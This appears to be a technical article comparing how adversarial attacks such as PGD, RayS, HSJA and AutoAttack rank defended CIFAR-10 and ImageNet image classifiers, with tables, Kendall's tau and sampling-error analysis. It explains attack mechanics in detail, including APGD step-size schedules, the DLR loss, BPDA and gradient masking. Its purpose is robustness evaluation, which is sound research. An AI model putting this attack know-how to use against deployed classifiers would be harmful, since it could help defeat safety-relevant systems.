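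The number of queries can reorder the attacks too. Ma and colleagues measured the mean L2 distance on the undefended vision transformer, where a smaller distance means a stronger attack:

| Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| HSJA | 19.4 | 5.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 25.3 | 4.6 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 11.3 | 3.6 |

Among the three attacks without surrogates, GeoDA is the strongest at 2,000 queries and the weakest at 10,000, while Sign-OPT is the reverse. A comparison of two defences with few queries therefore depends partly on how quickly the chosen attack makes early progress against each model. Chen and Gu raised the limit to 40,000 queries per image for their tests of defended networks, and found that robust accuracy and ADBD under RayS had levelled off after about 10,000 iterations.

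## Five defences under nine attacks: how the order changes

Those tests covered five defended networks, and Chen and Gu ran eight other attacks on the same five. The experiment dates from 2020, so it does not cover later defences, and it did not include AutoAttack. But it tested AT and TRADES against white-box, score-based and hard-label attacks at a single norm and budget.

All five networks are WideResNets, image networks with unusually wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 (the L-infinity budget). Chen and Gu drew 1,000 random test images and allowed up to 40,000 queries per image.

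Besides AT and TRADES, the experiment covered three newer variants of adversarial training, whose designers claimed state-of-the-art robust accuracy:

- Sensible Adversarial Training (SENSE) stops the training attack as soon as it finds a misclassified image, so the network often trains on milder perturbations than AT would use.
- Feature Scattering (FS) generates its training perturbations without using the labels.
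- Adversarial Interpolation Training (Interp below) alters the label along with the image and trains on the altered pair.

Four of the nine attacks are white-box: PGD and CW, each run with 20 steps and with 100. CW here means PGD with the C&W margin loss instead of cross-entropy. Two are score-based. SignHunter works out the sign of each gradient component from the scores, using cross-entropy, while Square Attack tries random square patches and uses the margin loss. The three hard-label attacks are RayS, HSJA and Sign-OPT.

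The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly. It leaves out the 20-step runs, which were always slightly weaker than the 100-step runs.

| Attack | AT | TRADES | SENSE | FS | Interp | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.0 | SENSE, FS, Interp, AT, TRADES |
| PGD-100 | 50.6 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 | Interp, FS, SENSE, TRADES, AT |
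| SignHunter | 50.9 | 56.1 | 61.9 | 67.3 | 73.6 | Interp, FS, SENSE, TRADES, AT |
| CW-100 | 51.5 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 54.8 | 68.9 | Interp, SENSE, TRADES, FS, AT |
| Square | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 69.0 | Interp, SENSE, TRADES, FS, AT |
| RayS | 54.0 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 46.9 | TRADES, AT, Interp, FS, SENSE |
| HSJA | 76.8 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 70.5 | AT, TRADES, Interp, FS, SENSE |
| Sign-OPT | 85.1 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 | SENSE, FS, AT, Interp, TRADES |
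| Lowest of all nine | 50.6 | 55.3 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 46.9 | TRADES, AT, Interp, FS, SENSE |

The seven attacks in the table produce five different orders. PGD-100 and SignHunter give the same order, although SignHunter has no access to gradients. CW-100 and Square also give the same order as each other. The attacks in each pair use the same surrogate loss, which here predicts the order better than the attacker's level of access does. The loss matters most for Feature Scattering, which is second under PGD-100 with 70.4% and fourth under CW-100 with 54.8%.

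The number of attack steps can also change the order. Under CW with 20 steps, Feature Scattering led TRADES by 57.2% to 55.6%, but with 100 steps TRADES led by half a percentage point.

### From PGD to RayS

PGD-100 ranks Adversarial Interpolation first and AT last. RayS ranks TRADES first and AT second, with the other three between 42.5% and 46.9%. Kendall's tau measures how far two such orders agree. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether both attacks put the same one ahead. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement,

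$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Five networks make ten pairs. Four pairs have the same order under PGD-100 and RayS: the three among Interp, FS and SENSE, and the pair in which TRADES ranks above AT. The other six, which compare AT or TRADES with one of the newer defences, have the reverse order. Tau is therefore (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

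Two random orders of five defences would give −0.2 or lower about 41% of the time, so the number alone cannot distinguish this result from chance. The pattern is more informative, because AT and TRADES move together from the bottom of the list to the top, while the order within that pair and among the other three defences stays the same.

Tau between CW-100 and RayS is also −0.2, so switching the white-box attack to the margin loss does not bring its ranking closer to that of RayS. Tau between HSJA and RayS is 0.8, because their rankings differ only in the order of AT and TRADES.

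The RayS order is also the exact reverse of the order by natural accuracy, with a tau of −1. This is consistent with robust training usually lowering natural accuracy, but five networks are too few to establish a rule. On the leaderboard that Chen and Gu maintain with their code, a network trained with extra data has 89.7% natural accuracy and 64.6% accuracy under RayS, both higher than those of TRADES.

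### The lowest score of each network

Every score in the table is an upper bound, so the lowest one for each network is the most informative. It comes from PGD-100 for AT, CW-100 for TRADES, and RayS for the other three. Ranking the networks by these lowest scores gives the same order as ranking them by RayS alone.

The comparison also shows that PGD-100 missed adversarial examples within the budget for at least 28.4% of the images on the Adversarial Interpolation network (75.3 − 46.9). The figure is at least 25.9% for Feature Scattering, 17.6% for SENSE and 1.0% for TRADES. For AT, no other attack in the experiment did better than PGD-100. Because the share of missed images varies so much between networks, PGD-100 is not a reliable way to rank them.

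RayS failed to find adversarial examples for some images that white-box attacks broke. Robust accuracy under RayS was 3.4 points higher than under PGD-100 for AT, and 2.0 points higher than under CW-100 for TRADES. Chen and Gu therefore describe white-box attacks as still the strongest against those two defences. They conclude that AT and TRADES remain the most robust of the five, and that the other three only look better under PGD and CW.

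The lowest scores support the second half of that conclusion more firmly than the first. The adversarial examples from RayS prove that the Interp network is at most 46.9% robust on these images, but no attack can prove that AT's true robust accuracy is higher than that. *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that AutoAttack later reduced accuracy to 49.10% for AT and 53.08% for TRADES, which is still above the other three networks' scores under RayS.

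The three newer defences may also be weaker than they appeared under RayS. *ADBA* (2024) describes a label-only attack that had a higher success rate than RayS on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and used fewer queries. Counting an image as robust only if all nine attacks fail on it, as AutoAttack does with its four, could lower every figure in the last row further.

### AT against TRADES

TRADES leads AT under every white-box and score-based attack and under RayS. Its lead is 5.7 points under PGD-100 and 3.3 under RayS. However, AT leads by 5.2 points under HSJA and 1.1 under Sign-OPT.

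The Sign-OPT result is very weak evidence about robustness. The attack lowered AT's accuracy from 87.4% to 85.1% and that of TRADES from 85.4% to 84.0%, so it found adversarial examples for about 2% of the images. AT leads under Sign-OPT mainly because it started two points ahead. The order of the five networks under Sign-OPT matches their order by natural accuracy, except that Interp drops below AT. Sign-OPT succeeded on 2.6% of the images that AT had classified correctly and 1.6% of those that TRADES had, a measure that would put TRADES ahead. Chen and Gu attribute the attack's weakness to its L2 design.

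HSJA was more successful, breaking 12% of the images that AT had classified correctly and 16% of those that TRADES had. AT's higher natural accuracy therefore explains only 2.0 points of its 5.2-point lead over TRADES under this attack. Despite its near-perfect result on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, HSJA was weak against both defences. On the same images, RayS broke 38% for AT and 33% for TRADES.

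AT ranks above TRADES under HSJA because the attack performed worse against AT. HSJA's figure is 26.2 points above the lowest score for AT and 16.3 points above the lowest score for TRADES. That 9.9-point difference outweighs TRADES's 4.7-point lead on the lowest scores and puts AT 5.2 points ahead. Chen and Gu do not explain why HSJA performed worse against AT.

A weaker attack can still show that a network is less robust than it appears under a stronger one. HSJA reduced the Interp network's accuracy to 70.5%, compared with 75.3% under PGD-100, even though it left AT's accuracy more than 20 points higher than PGD-100 did.

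### Average decision boundary distance

Chen and Gu also compare the networks by average decision boundary distance (ADBD), measured here in L-infinity over all the test images. White-box attacks such as PGD search only within the perturbation budget and give no distance for an image on which they fail, so the paper reports ADBD only for the hard-label attacks.

Many papers instead report the average distortion of only the successful adversarial examples, which depends on the chosen budget. Under the white-box and score-based attacks here, this average was always close to 0.031 because those attacks tend to use the whole budget, so it could not have distinguished the five networks.

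*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) defines Empirical Boundary Distance, an older style of measure that doesn't require an attack. The evaluator draws a set of random directions at right angles to each other, measures the distance to the boundary along each, keeps the shortest distance for each image and averages over the images. The result will usually be far larger than the true distance, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the best one. ADBD improves on this measure to the extent that the attack finds better directions.

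| ADBD found by | AT | TRADES | SENSE | FS | Interp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| HSJA | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Sign-OPT | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.169 |

AT and TRADES rank above the other defences by this measure under all three attacks. HSJA's distances give the same order as RayS, but its accuracies do not. Under Sign-OPT, SENSE has the highest robust accuracy of the five but one of the shortest distances. The distances retain some information about images for which the attack never found an adversarial example within the budget. However, they are not reliable estimates of the distance to the decision boundary, since Sign-OPT's 0.202 for AT is more than five times the distance that RayS found for the same network.

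Under HSJA, AT has the higher robust accuracy (76.8% against 71.6%), but TRADES has the larger ADBD (0.064 against 0.060). If misclassified images count as distance zero and the images HSJA broke lie between 0 and 0.031, the published figures imply that the surviving images are on average about 0.073 to 0.079 from the boundary HSJA found for AT, and 0.083 to 0.090 for TRADES. HSJA found adversarial examples within the budget for more of the TRADES images, but those it found for the remaining images were farther away on average.

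Counting misclassified images as zero follows the RayS code that Chen and Gu released. The code averages over every test image, and its bisection normally shrinks the distance nearly to zero for an image the network already misclassifies. These images therefore lower the ADBD of a network with low natural accuracy before any attack begins. Leaving them out increases TRADES's lead over AT under RayS from about 7% to 9%.

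The leaderboard ranks sixteen networks by ADBD, and for several of them ADBD and robust accuracy disagree. TRADES and a faster variant called Backward Smoothing both have an ADBD of 0.0403, but their accuracies under RayS are 57.3% and 55.1%. Another defence, MMA, has almost the same ADBD as the original AT network (0.0345 and 0.0344), but its accuracy is three points lower. Chen and Gu recommend ADBD as a complement to robust accuracy, and AutoAttack for the best estimate of robust accuracy.

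### Sampling error

With 1,000 test images, some of these gaps could be accidents of which images Chen and Gu happened to draw. If two networks have measured accuracies p₁ and p₂ on separate samples of n images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Under RayS, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two networks is √((0.540 × 0.460 + 0.573 × 0.427)/1000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The gap of 3.3 points is about 1.5 standard errors. If the networks were equally accurate under the attack, a gap of two standard errors or more would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

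| Attack | Leader | Gap (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | TRADES | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| SignHunter | TRADES | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| CW-100 | TRADES | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Square | TRADES | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| RayS | TRADES | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| HSJA | AT | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Sign-OPT | AT | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The order of AT and TRADES reverses between PGD-100 and HSJA, and the gap is more than two standard errors under each attack. A new sample of images would probably show the same reversal, though it would still reflect the images that HSJA misses. The reversal between RayS and HSJA is less certain because RayS does not clearly separate the two networks. AT's lead under Sign-OPT could easily be due to chance.

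The larger reversal, between the two established defences and the three newer ones, is much better supported. Six pairs of defences change order between PGD-100 and RayS, and for five of them the gap exceeds three standard errors under both attacks. The exception is SENSE and TRADES, because SENSE leads by only 1.7 standard errors under PGD-100. The order of the three newer defences under RayS is uncertain because the gaps between neighbours are about one standard error each.

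The ADBD figures cannot be checked this way because the paper does not report the spread of the distances, so it is unclear whether the difference between 0.060 and 0.064 under HSJA exceeds the noise.

These calculations treat the samples as independent, which probably overstates the error. The released code reads the CIFAR-10 test images in a fixed order, so a run limited to 1,000 images uses the same 1,000 for every network. Images that are hard for AT are often hard for TRADES too, and on a shared sample only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong add noise to the comparison. If the two networks disagreed on 20% of the images under RayS, the standard error would fall to 1.4 points and the 3.3-point gap would rise to 2.3 standard errors. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

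The number of images is also in some doubt. The leaderboard page lists the full test set of 10,000 images as its basis, but its RayS accuracies for four of the five defences match the paper's to the last digit. (The exception is SENSE, with 43.9% instead of the paper's 42.5%.) Moving from 1,000 images to 10,000 would normally shift an accuracy by a point or so, which suggests that both sets of figures come from the same runs. If those runs used all 10,000 images, the RayS gap between AT and TRADES would be 4.7 standard errors, and TRADES would clearly lead.

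### Differences in training

A larger sample would settle the order of these particular networks, but other networks trained by the same two methods could come out differently. The leaderboard lists AT three times:

| Network | Robust accuracy under RayS | ADBD |
|---|---|---|
| AT, original | 50.7% | 0.0344 |
| AT, retrained (the one in the experiment) | 54.0% | 0.0377 |
| TRADES | 57.3% | 0.0403 |
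| AT with early stopping, wider network | 58.6% | 0.0404 |

Retraining AT raised its accuracy by 3.3 points, but it is still 3.3 points below TRADES. The fourth network is more accurate than TRADES, although part of its gain may come from its greater width.

Early stopping means ending training before robust accuracy on unseen images starts to decline. On the project page *robust overfitting*, Rice, Wong and Kolter report that early stopping improves the robust error of AT by 8%, making it as good as TRADES or slightly better. They add that the published TRADES results also depend on early stopping, and that TRADES gets significantly worse when trained to convergence.

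Small differences in training settings can affect robust accuracy almost as much as the choice of defence. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared the settings in the TRADES code with those of Rice, Wong and Kolter. The two differ in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), in the random start of the training attack, and in how the network normalises its activations while that attack runs. On CIFAR-10 these differences alone could change robust accuracy by 5%, compared with the 5.7 points between AT and TRADES under PGD-100.

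## The case for ranking defences by white-box attacks

Chen and Gu's experiment produced several rankings of the same five networks, and one view is that white-box attacks should decide between them. Accuracy measured under attack can only overstate true robust accuracy, so the lowest measurement is the closest to it, and an attacker who can read the weights has the best chance of producing that measurement.

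An evaluator with full access can run both gradient-based and label-only attacks and keep whichever result is lower, so this view doesn't require gradient-based attacks to be stronger every time. A ranking from a weak attack partly reflects where that attack fails, as HSJA's ranking of AT and TRADES did.

Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model fully. They object that the accuracies on the RayS leaderboard tend to be too high, even compared with those reported in the defences' original papers. For example, the original AT network has 50.7% accuracy under RayS but 47.04% in its designers' own PGD evaluation.

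PGD is also a white-box attack, and it ranked Adversarial Interpolation first and AT last, which counts against this view. A supporter would reply that the fault lay in how people usually run PGD, and that a better white-box attack would have produced the right ranking without a hard-label attack. Published AutoAttack results can be used to check this.

### AutoAttack part by part

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed PGD's failures on its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. They built AutoAttack from two improved versions of PGD and two attacks that work differently. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so users cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

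The improved PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last check. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move, to keep the search from changing direction abruptly.

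Cross-entropy causes trouble when a model is very confident. Write z for the model's raw class scores, which the network converts into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image x with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

If the scores are (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and PGD can use the gradient. Multiplying all the model's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the class it predicts for any image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of e^−1000 or less, which a computer rounds to zero. Every term of the gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

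Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. The network had 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

Their remedy is a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR; "logits" is another name for the raw scores):

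$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest score and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest. The loss is positive when the model misclassifies the image. For the scores (2, 1, 0) it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and it is the same for (2000, 1000, 0). The C&W margin loss has the same numerator but no denominator, so it would change from −1 to −1,000.

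AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The denominator changes because the original would fix the loss at −1 whenever the model classified the image correctly and t had the third-highest score. On CIFAR-10 the attack targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB, the third part of AutoAttack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, whereas APGD searches for any such perturbation within the budget. FAB uses the gradients of the scores to compute a flat approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class. AutoAttack also runs it against nine target classes. Croce and Hein report that FAB can work on models that mask their gradients, even though it relies on gradients.

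The fourth part of AutoAttack is Square Attack, which is score-based. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, reads the new class scores, and keeps the change if the loss has improved. The squares get smaller over the run, and each image gets one run of 5,000 queries. Square Attack never estimates a gradient, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. How much each attack adds depends on the network. On the TRADES network, out of 10,000 test images, the other three attacks together broke only 2 that targeted APGD had missed, compared with 171 on the SENSE network.

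Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. Most of the improvement over PGD came from changing the loss function. Across the 43 networks with L-infinity defences, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

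### AutoAttack on the five defences

Croce and Hein's 49 networks include all five defences that Chen and Gu compared. The table gives each defence's robust accuracy, in percent, on the full CIFAR-10 test set under each part of AutoAttack and under untargeted DLR, which Croce and Hein tested separately.

| Attack | AT | TRADES | SENSE | FS | Interp | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
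| None | 87.14 | 84.92 | 91.51 | 89.98 | 90.25 | SENSE, Interp, FS, AT, TRADES |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 55.28 | 56.64 | 64.42 | 71.40 | Interp, FS, SENSE, TRADES, AT |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 46.03 | 54.04 | 48.41 | 48.96 | 49.40 | TRADES, Interp, FS, SENSE, AT |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28 | 53.10 | 35.93 | 37.29 | 37.54 | TRADES, AT, Interp, FS, SENSE |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75 | 53.45 | 35.41 | 38.48 | 38.99 | TRADES, AT, Interp, FS, SENSE |
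| Square | 53.10 | 59.43 | 61.30 | 59.12 | 66.88 | Interp, SENSE, TRADES, FS, AT |
| AutoAttack | 44.04 | 53.08 | 34.22 | 36.64 | 36.45 | TRADES, AT, FS, Interp, SENSE |

Two white-box attacks, targeted APGD and FAB, rank the defences in exactly the same order as RayS, with the three newer ones below AT and TRADES. Square Attack, the only part of AutoAttack that works without gradients, ranks Adversarial Interpolation first and AT last. White-box access was therefore enough to reveal the weakness of the three newer defences, and their designers missed it because of the particular attacks they ran.

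A better step size did not fix that fault, since APGD with cross-entropy gives the same order as Chen and Gu's 100-step PGD. Replacing the loss with untargeted DLR lowered Adversarial Interpolation by 22 points and put TRADES first, but AT was still last. The three newer defences fell below AT only when APGD targeted each wrong class separately. They each lost about another 12 points, while AT and TRADES lost less than two. Part of that drop may come from the extra runs, because the targeted attack made nine per image and the untargeted one made five.

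With 10,000 images, AT's lead of 7.4 points over Feature Scattering under AutoAttack is more than ten standard errors. The 0.2-point gap between Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation is well within sampling error.

The two experiments used different AT networks. Croce and Hein attacked the one that Mądry and colleagues released, while Chen and Gu's main comparison used a retrained one. Retraining also helps AT under AutoAttack, where the Backward Smoothing paper reports 49.10%, so AT ranks above the three newer defences with either network.

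The clean accuracies of the other four networks differ between the experiments by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Identical networks would have identical clean accuracies on the full test set, but if Chen and Gu used 1,000 images, chance could explain the differences, so these may well be the same four networks. The budgets were also almost the same, at 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 (0.0314) for the rest.

If the networks are the same, AutoAttack's upper bounds for the three newer defences are about 8 to 10 points tighter than those from RayS.

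Newer networks show the same weakness of cross-entropy on a smaller scale. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained with the help of diffusion models, which generate extra training images:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, untargeted DLR | APGD, targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
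| WideResNet-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.29% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 70.73% |

Plain PGD with the cross-entropy loss overstates robust accuracy by about three points for both networks, so it still ranks them correctly. However, it overstated the robust accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation by at least 34 points and that of AT by less than one. It can therefore rank networks with similar training correctly but fail badly when a new defence changes how the network responds to the loss.

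Targeted APGD takes about seven times as much computing time as the untargeted version. Al-Najjar and Jelasity got most of the benefit without the extra computing time by starting with cross-entropy and then switching to untargeted DLR. This hybrid, with a further change to how the search starts, reduced the smaller network's accuracy to 67.44%.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, *RobustBench*, applies this view in a public ranking. *VanillaBench* calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network, starting with the white-box parts and passing only the images that the network still classifies correctly to the next attack. They also accept results from other attacks, especially adaptive ones, which are designed for one particular defence. The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's result next to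 the lowest robust accuracy reported, and the lower figure determines the rank.

Croce and colleagues exclude models whose gradients are mostly zero, models that use randomness when they classify, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image. They argue that such designs usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test measures them reliably. These exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy but leave some defences out.

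RobustBench lists 99 networks for CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, the newest of them from papers of 2024:

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 65 | AT with early stopping, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 67 | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 79 | AT, original, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
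| 88 | Feature Scattering | 89.98% | 36.64% |
| 89 | Adversarial Interpolation | 90.25% | 36.45% |
| 91 | SENSE | 91.51% | 34.22% |

The leading network scores more than 20 points above TRADES, but it is much larger and was trained on far more images, so the gap does not reflect the training method alone. The original AT network scores nine points below TRADES. The AT network with early stopping, which is twice as wide, scores slightly above TRADES, as it does under RayS.

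### Whether white-box results predict black-box results

If white-box attacks measure something close to true robustness, their ranking of defences should roughly predict the ranking under any other strong attack. The two public leaderboards allow a rough check because they share at least nine networks: the six below the leader in the RobustBench table, plus Backward Smoothing, MMA and a network trained with extra data.

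RayS and AutoAttack give the same order for 35 of the 36 pairs of defences. The exception is Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, which have nearly equal scores under AutoAttack. This comparison assumes that both leaderboards tested the same released network for each paper.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested the prediction on ImageNet. They ran 14 black-box attacks on each of nine defended networks from RobustBench, using 5,000 images and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Most of the attacks were transfer attacks, which build a perturbation on a surrogate network and try it on the target. Two, Square Attack and SignFlip, used only the target's outputs, and SignFlip used only the predicted labels.

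The table gives the success rates, in percent, on seven of the networks. A lower rate means a more robust network. The first three had standard adversarial training. The other four are larger and also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

| Network | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 3.79 |
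| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.90 | 1.63 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 8.71 | 1.28 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.42 |

Square Attack ranks the seven networks exactly as AutoAttack does. SignFlip orders 3 of the 21 pairs differently, all among the four strongest networks, where its success rates differ by less than 0.4 points. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can stand in for black-box robustness. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this agreement suggests, because 12 of the 21 pairs compare a ResNet with a much stronger network, and almost any working attack would rank those correctly.

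Transfer attacks fit the prediction less well. AutoAttack succeeds more often on ResNet-18 than on ResNet-50, but 11 of the 14 black-box attacks succeed more often on ResNet-50. All 11 rely on surrogates and succeed on fewer than 3% of the images, so the difference may depend more on which target resembles the surrogates than on which is more robust.

The clearest exception is a defence that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 58.50%, the second highest of the nine, but seven of the black-box attacks succeed on it more often than on networks with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that perturbations from ordinary surrogates transfer easily to the ordinary network.

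An experiment with BASES supports the argument against ranking defences by weak attacks. BASES combines several surrogate models and adjusts their weights using the target's outputs. Against Swin-L, it succeeded on 1.26% of images when all its surrogates were undefended and on 12.55% when they were robust. The target was the same both times, so the lower figure mostly reflected a poor choice of surrogates.

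*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine recent defences against black-box attackers who adapted to them, and seven improved accuracy by less than 25%. These earlier results were less encouraging about defences than those of *RobustBlack*, which drew its networks from a leaderboard that had already screened them with AutoAttack. A designer's claim of robustness is therefore a much poorer guide to black-box results than a strong independent white-box test.

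### When AutoAttack itself fails

A defence can score well on a fixed test because it happens to defeat the particular attacks in that test. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks because its maintainers expect some defences to fit the standard test too closely.

The leaderboard documents several such cases. MeanSparse adds an operation to an already trained network that removes small variations in its internal features. Stable Neural ODE adds a block that solves a differential equation. The table compares each modified network with the network it started from, using figures from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and from RobustBench's separate ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

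| Addition and starting network | Before | After, AutoAttack | After, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE on a WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

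Every addition shows an improvement under AutoAttack, but a further attack removes that improvement in each case. In the first row, the choice of attack also determines which network ranks first on CIFAR-10.

For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was still white-box. It combined APGD with BPDA, which runs the image through the real network but, when computing gradients, replaces an operation that would disrupt them with a smooth approximation. For Stable Neural ODE, the evaluators added APGD perturbations built on the starting network. These cases are evidence against relying on AutoAttack alone, but they fit the broader view that an evaluator with full access to a model should keep looking for attacks that lower its robust accuracy.

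Attacks can overfit as well. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may work especially well on the AT and TRADES networks because researchers so often test new attacks on them. This bias would make the two look worse relative to other defences, so it cannot explain why they rank above the three newer ones. AT's figure also seems fairly settled, since the best attack on that network on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best when Croce and colleagues wrote.

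k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes, is a harder case for the white-box view. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. APGD reduced this to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while FAB did not break any images. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

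Even that figure was far too high. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. In response, Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished.

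## The case that gradient attacks alone overstate robustness

AutoAttack's warning applies a rule from Athalye and colleagues (2018) that if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on a model, this is a sign that the model's gradients are misleading. An evaluator who runs only gradient attacks cannot make this comparison, and may mistake a model with useless gradients for a robust one.

### How gradients come to mislead an attack

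The simplest cause is saturation. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, as happened when all the scores were multiplied by 1,000. Gradients can also vanish during a long computation. PixelDefend cleans an image in so many steps that its designers thought nobody could usefully differentiate through them. They claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead and reduced the accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that SPSA reached using only scores.

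Shattered gradients come from discontinuous operations. The defence thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.68 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, but raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. The network's output can change a great deal at that point, and the gradient does not reflect this change.

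Some defences make random choices while classifying, which makes their gradients random too. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly drops some of the network's internal units for every image. A gradient computed with one set of dropped units may point in a poor direction for the next. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients over ten random draws, fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

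In all of these cases, the design of the defence breaks the gradient. An attack can also fail when the gradients are correct and nonzero, if the loss has many small peaks around each image, because PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) found this in networks trained with two methods that take little compute and don't use adversarial examples in training. Logit squeezing penalises large raw scores, and clean logit pairing pulls the scores of different clean images towards each other.

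The table shows accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at an L-infinity budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| SPSA, one start | 54.1% | 44.8% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 0.2, one start | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
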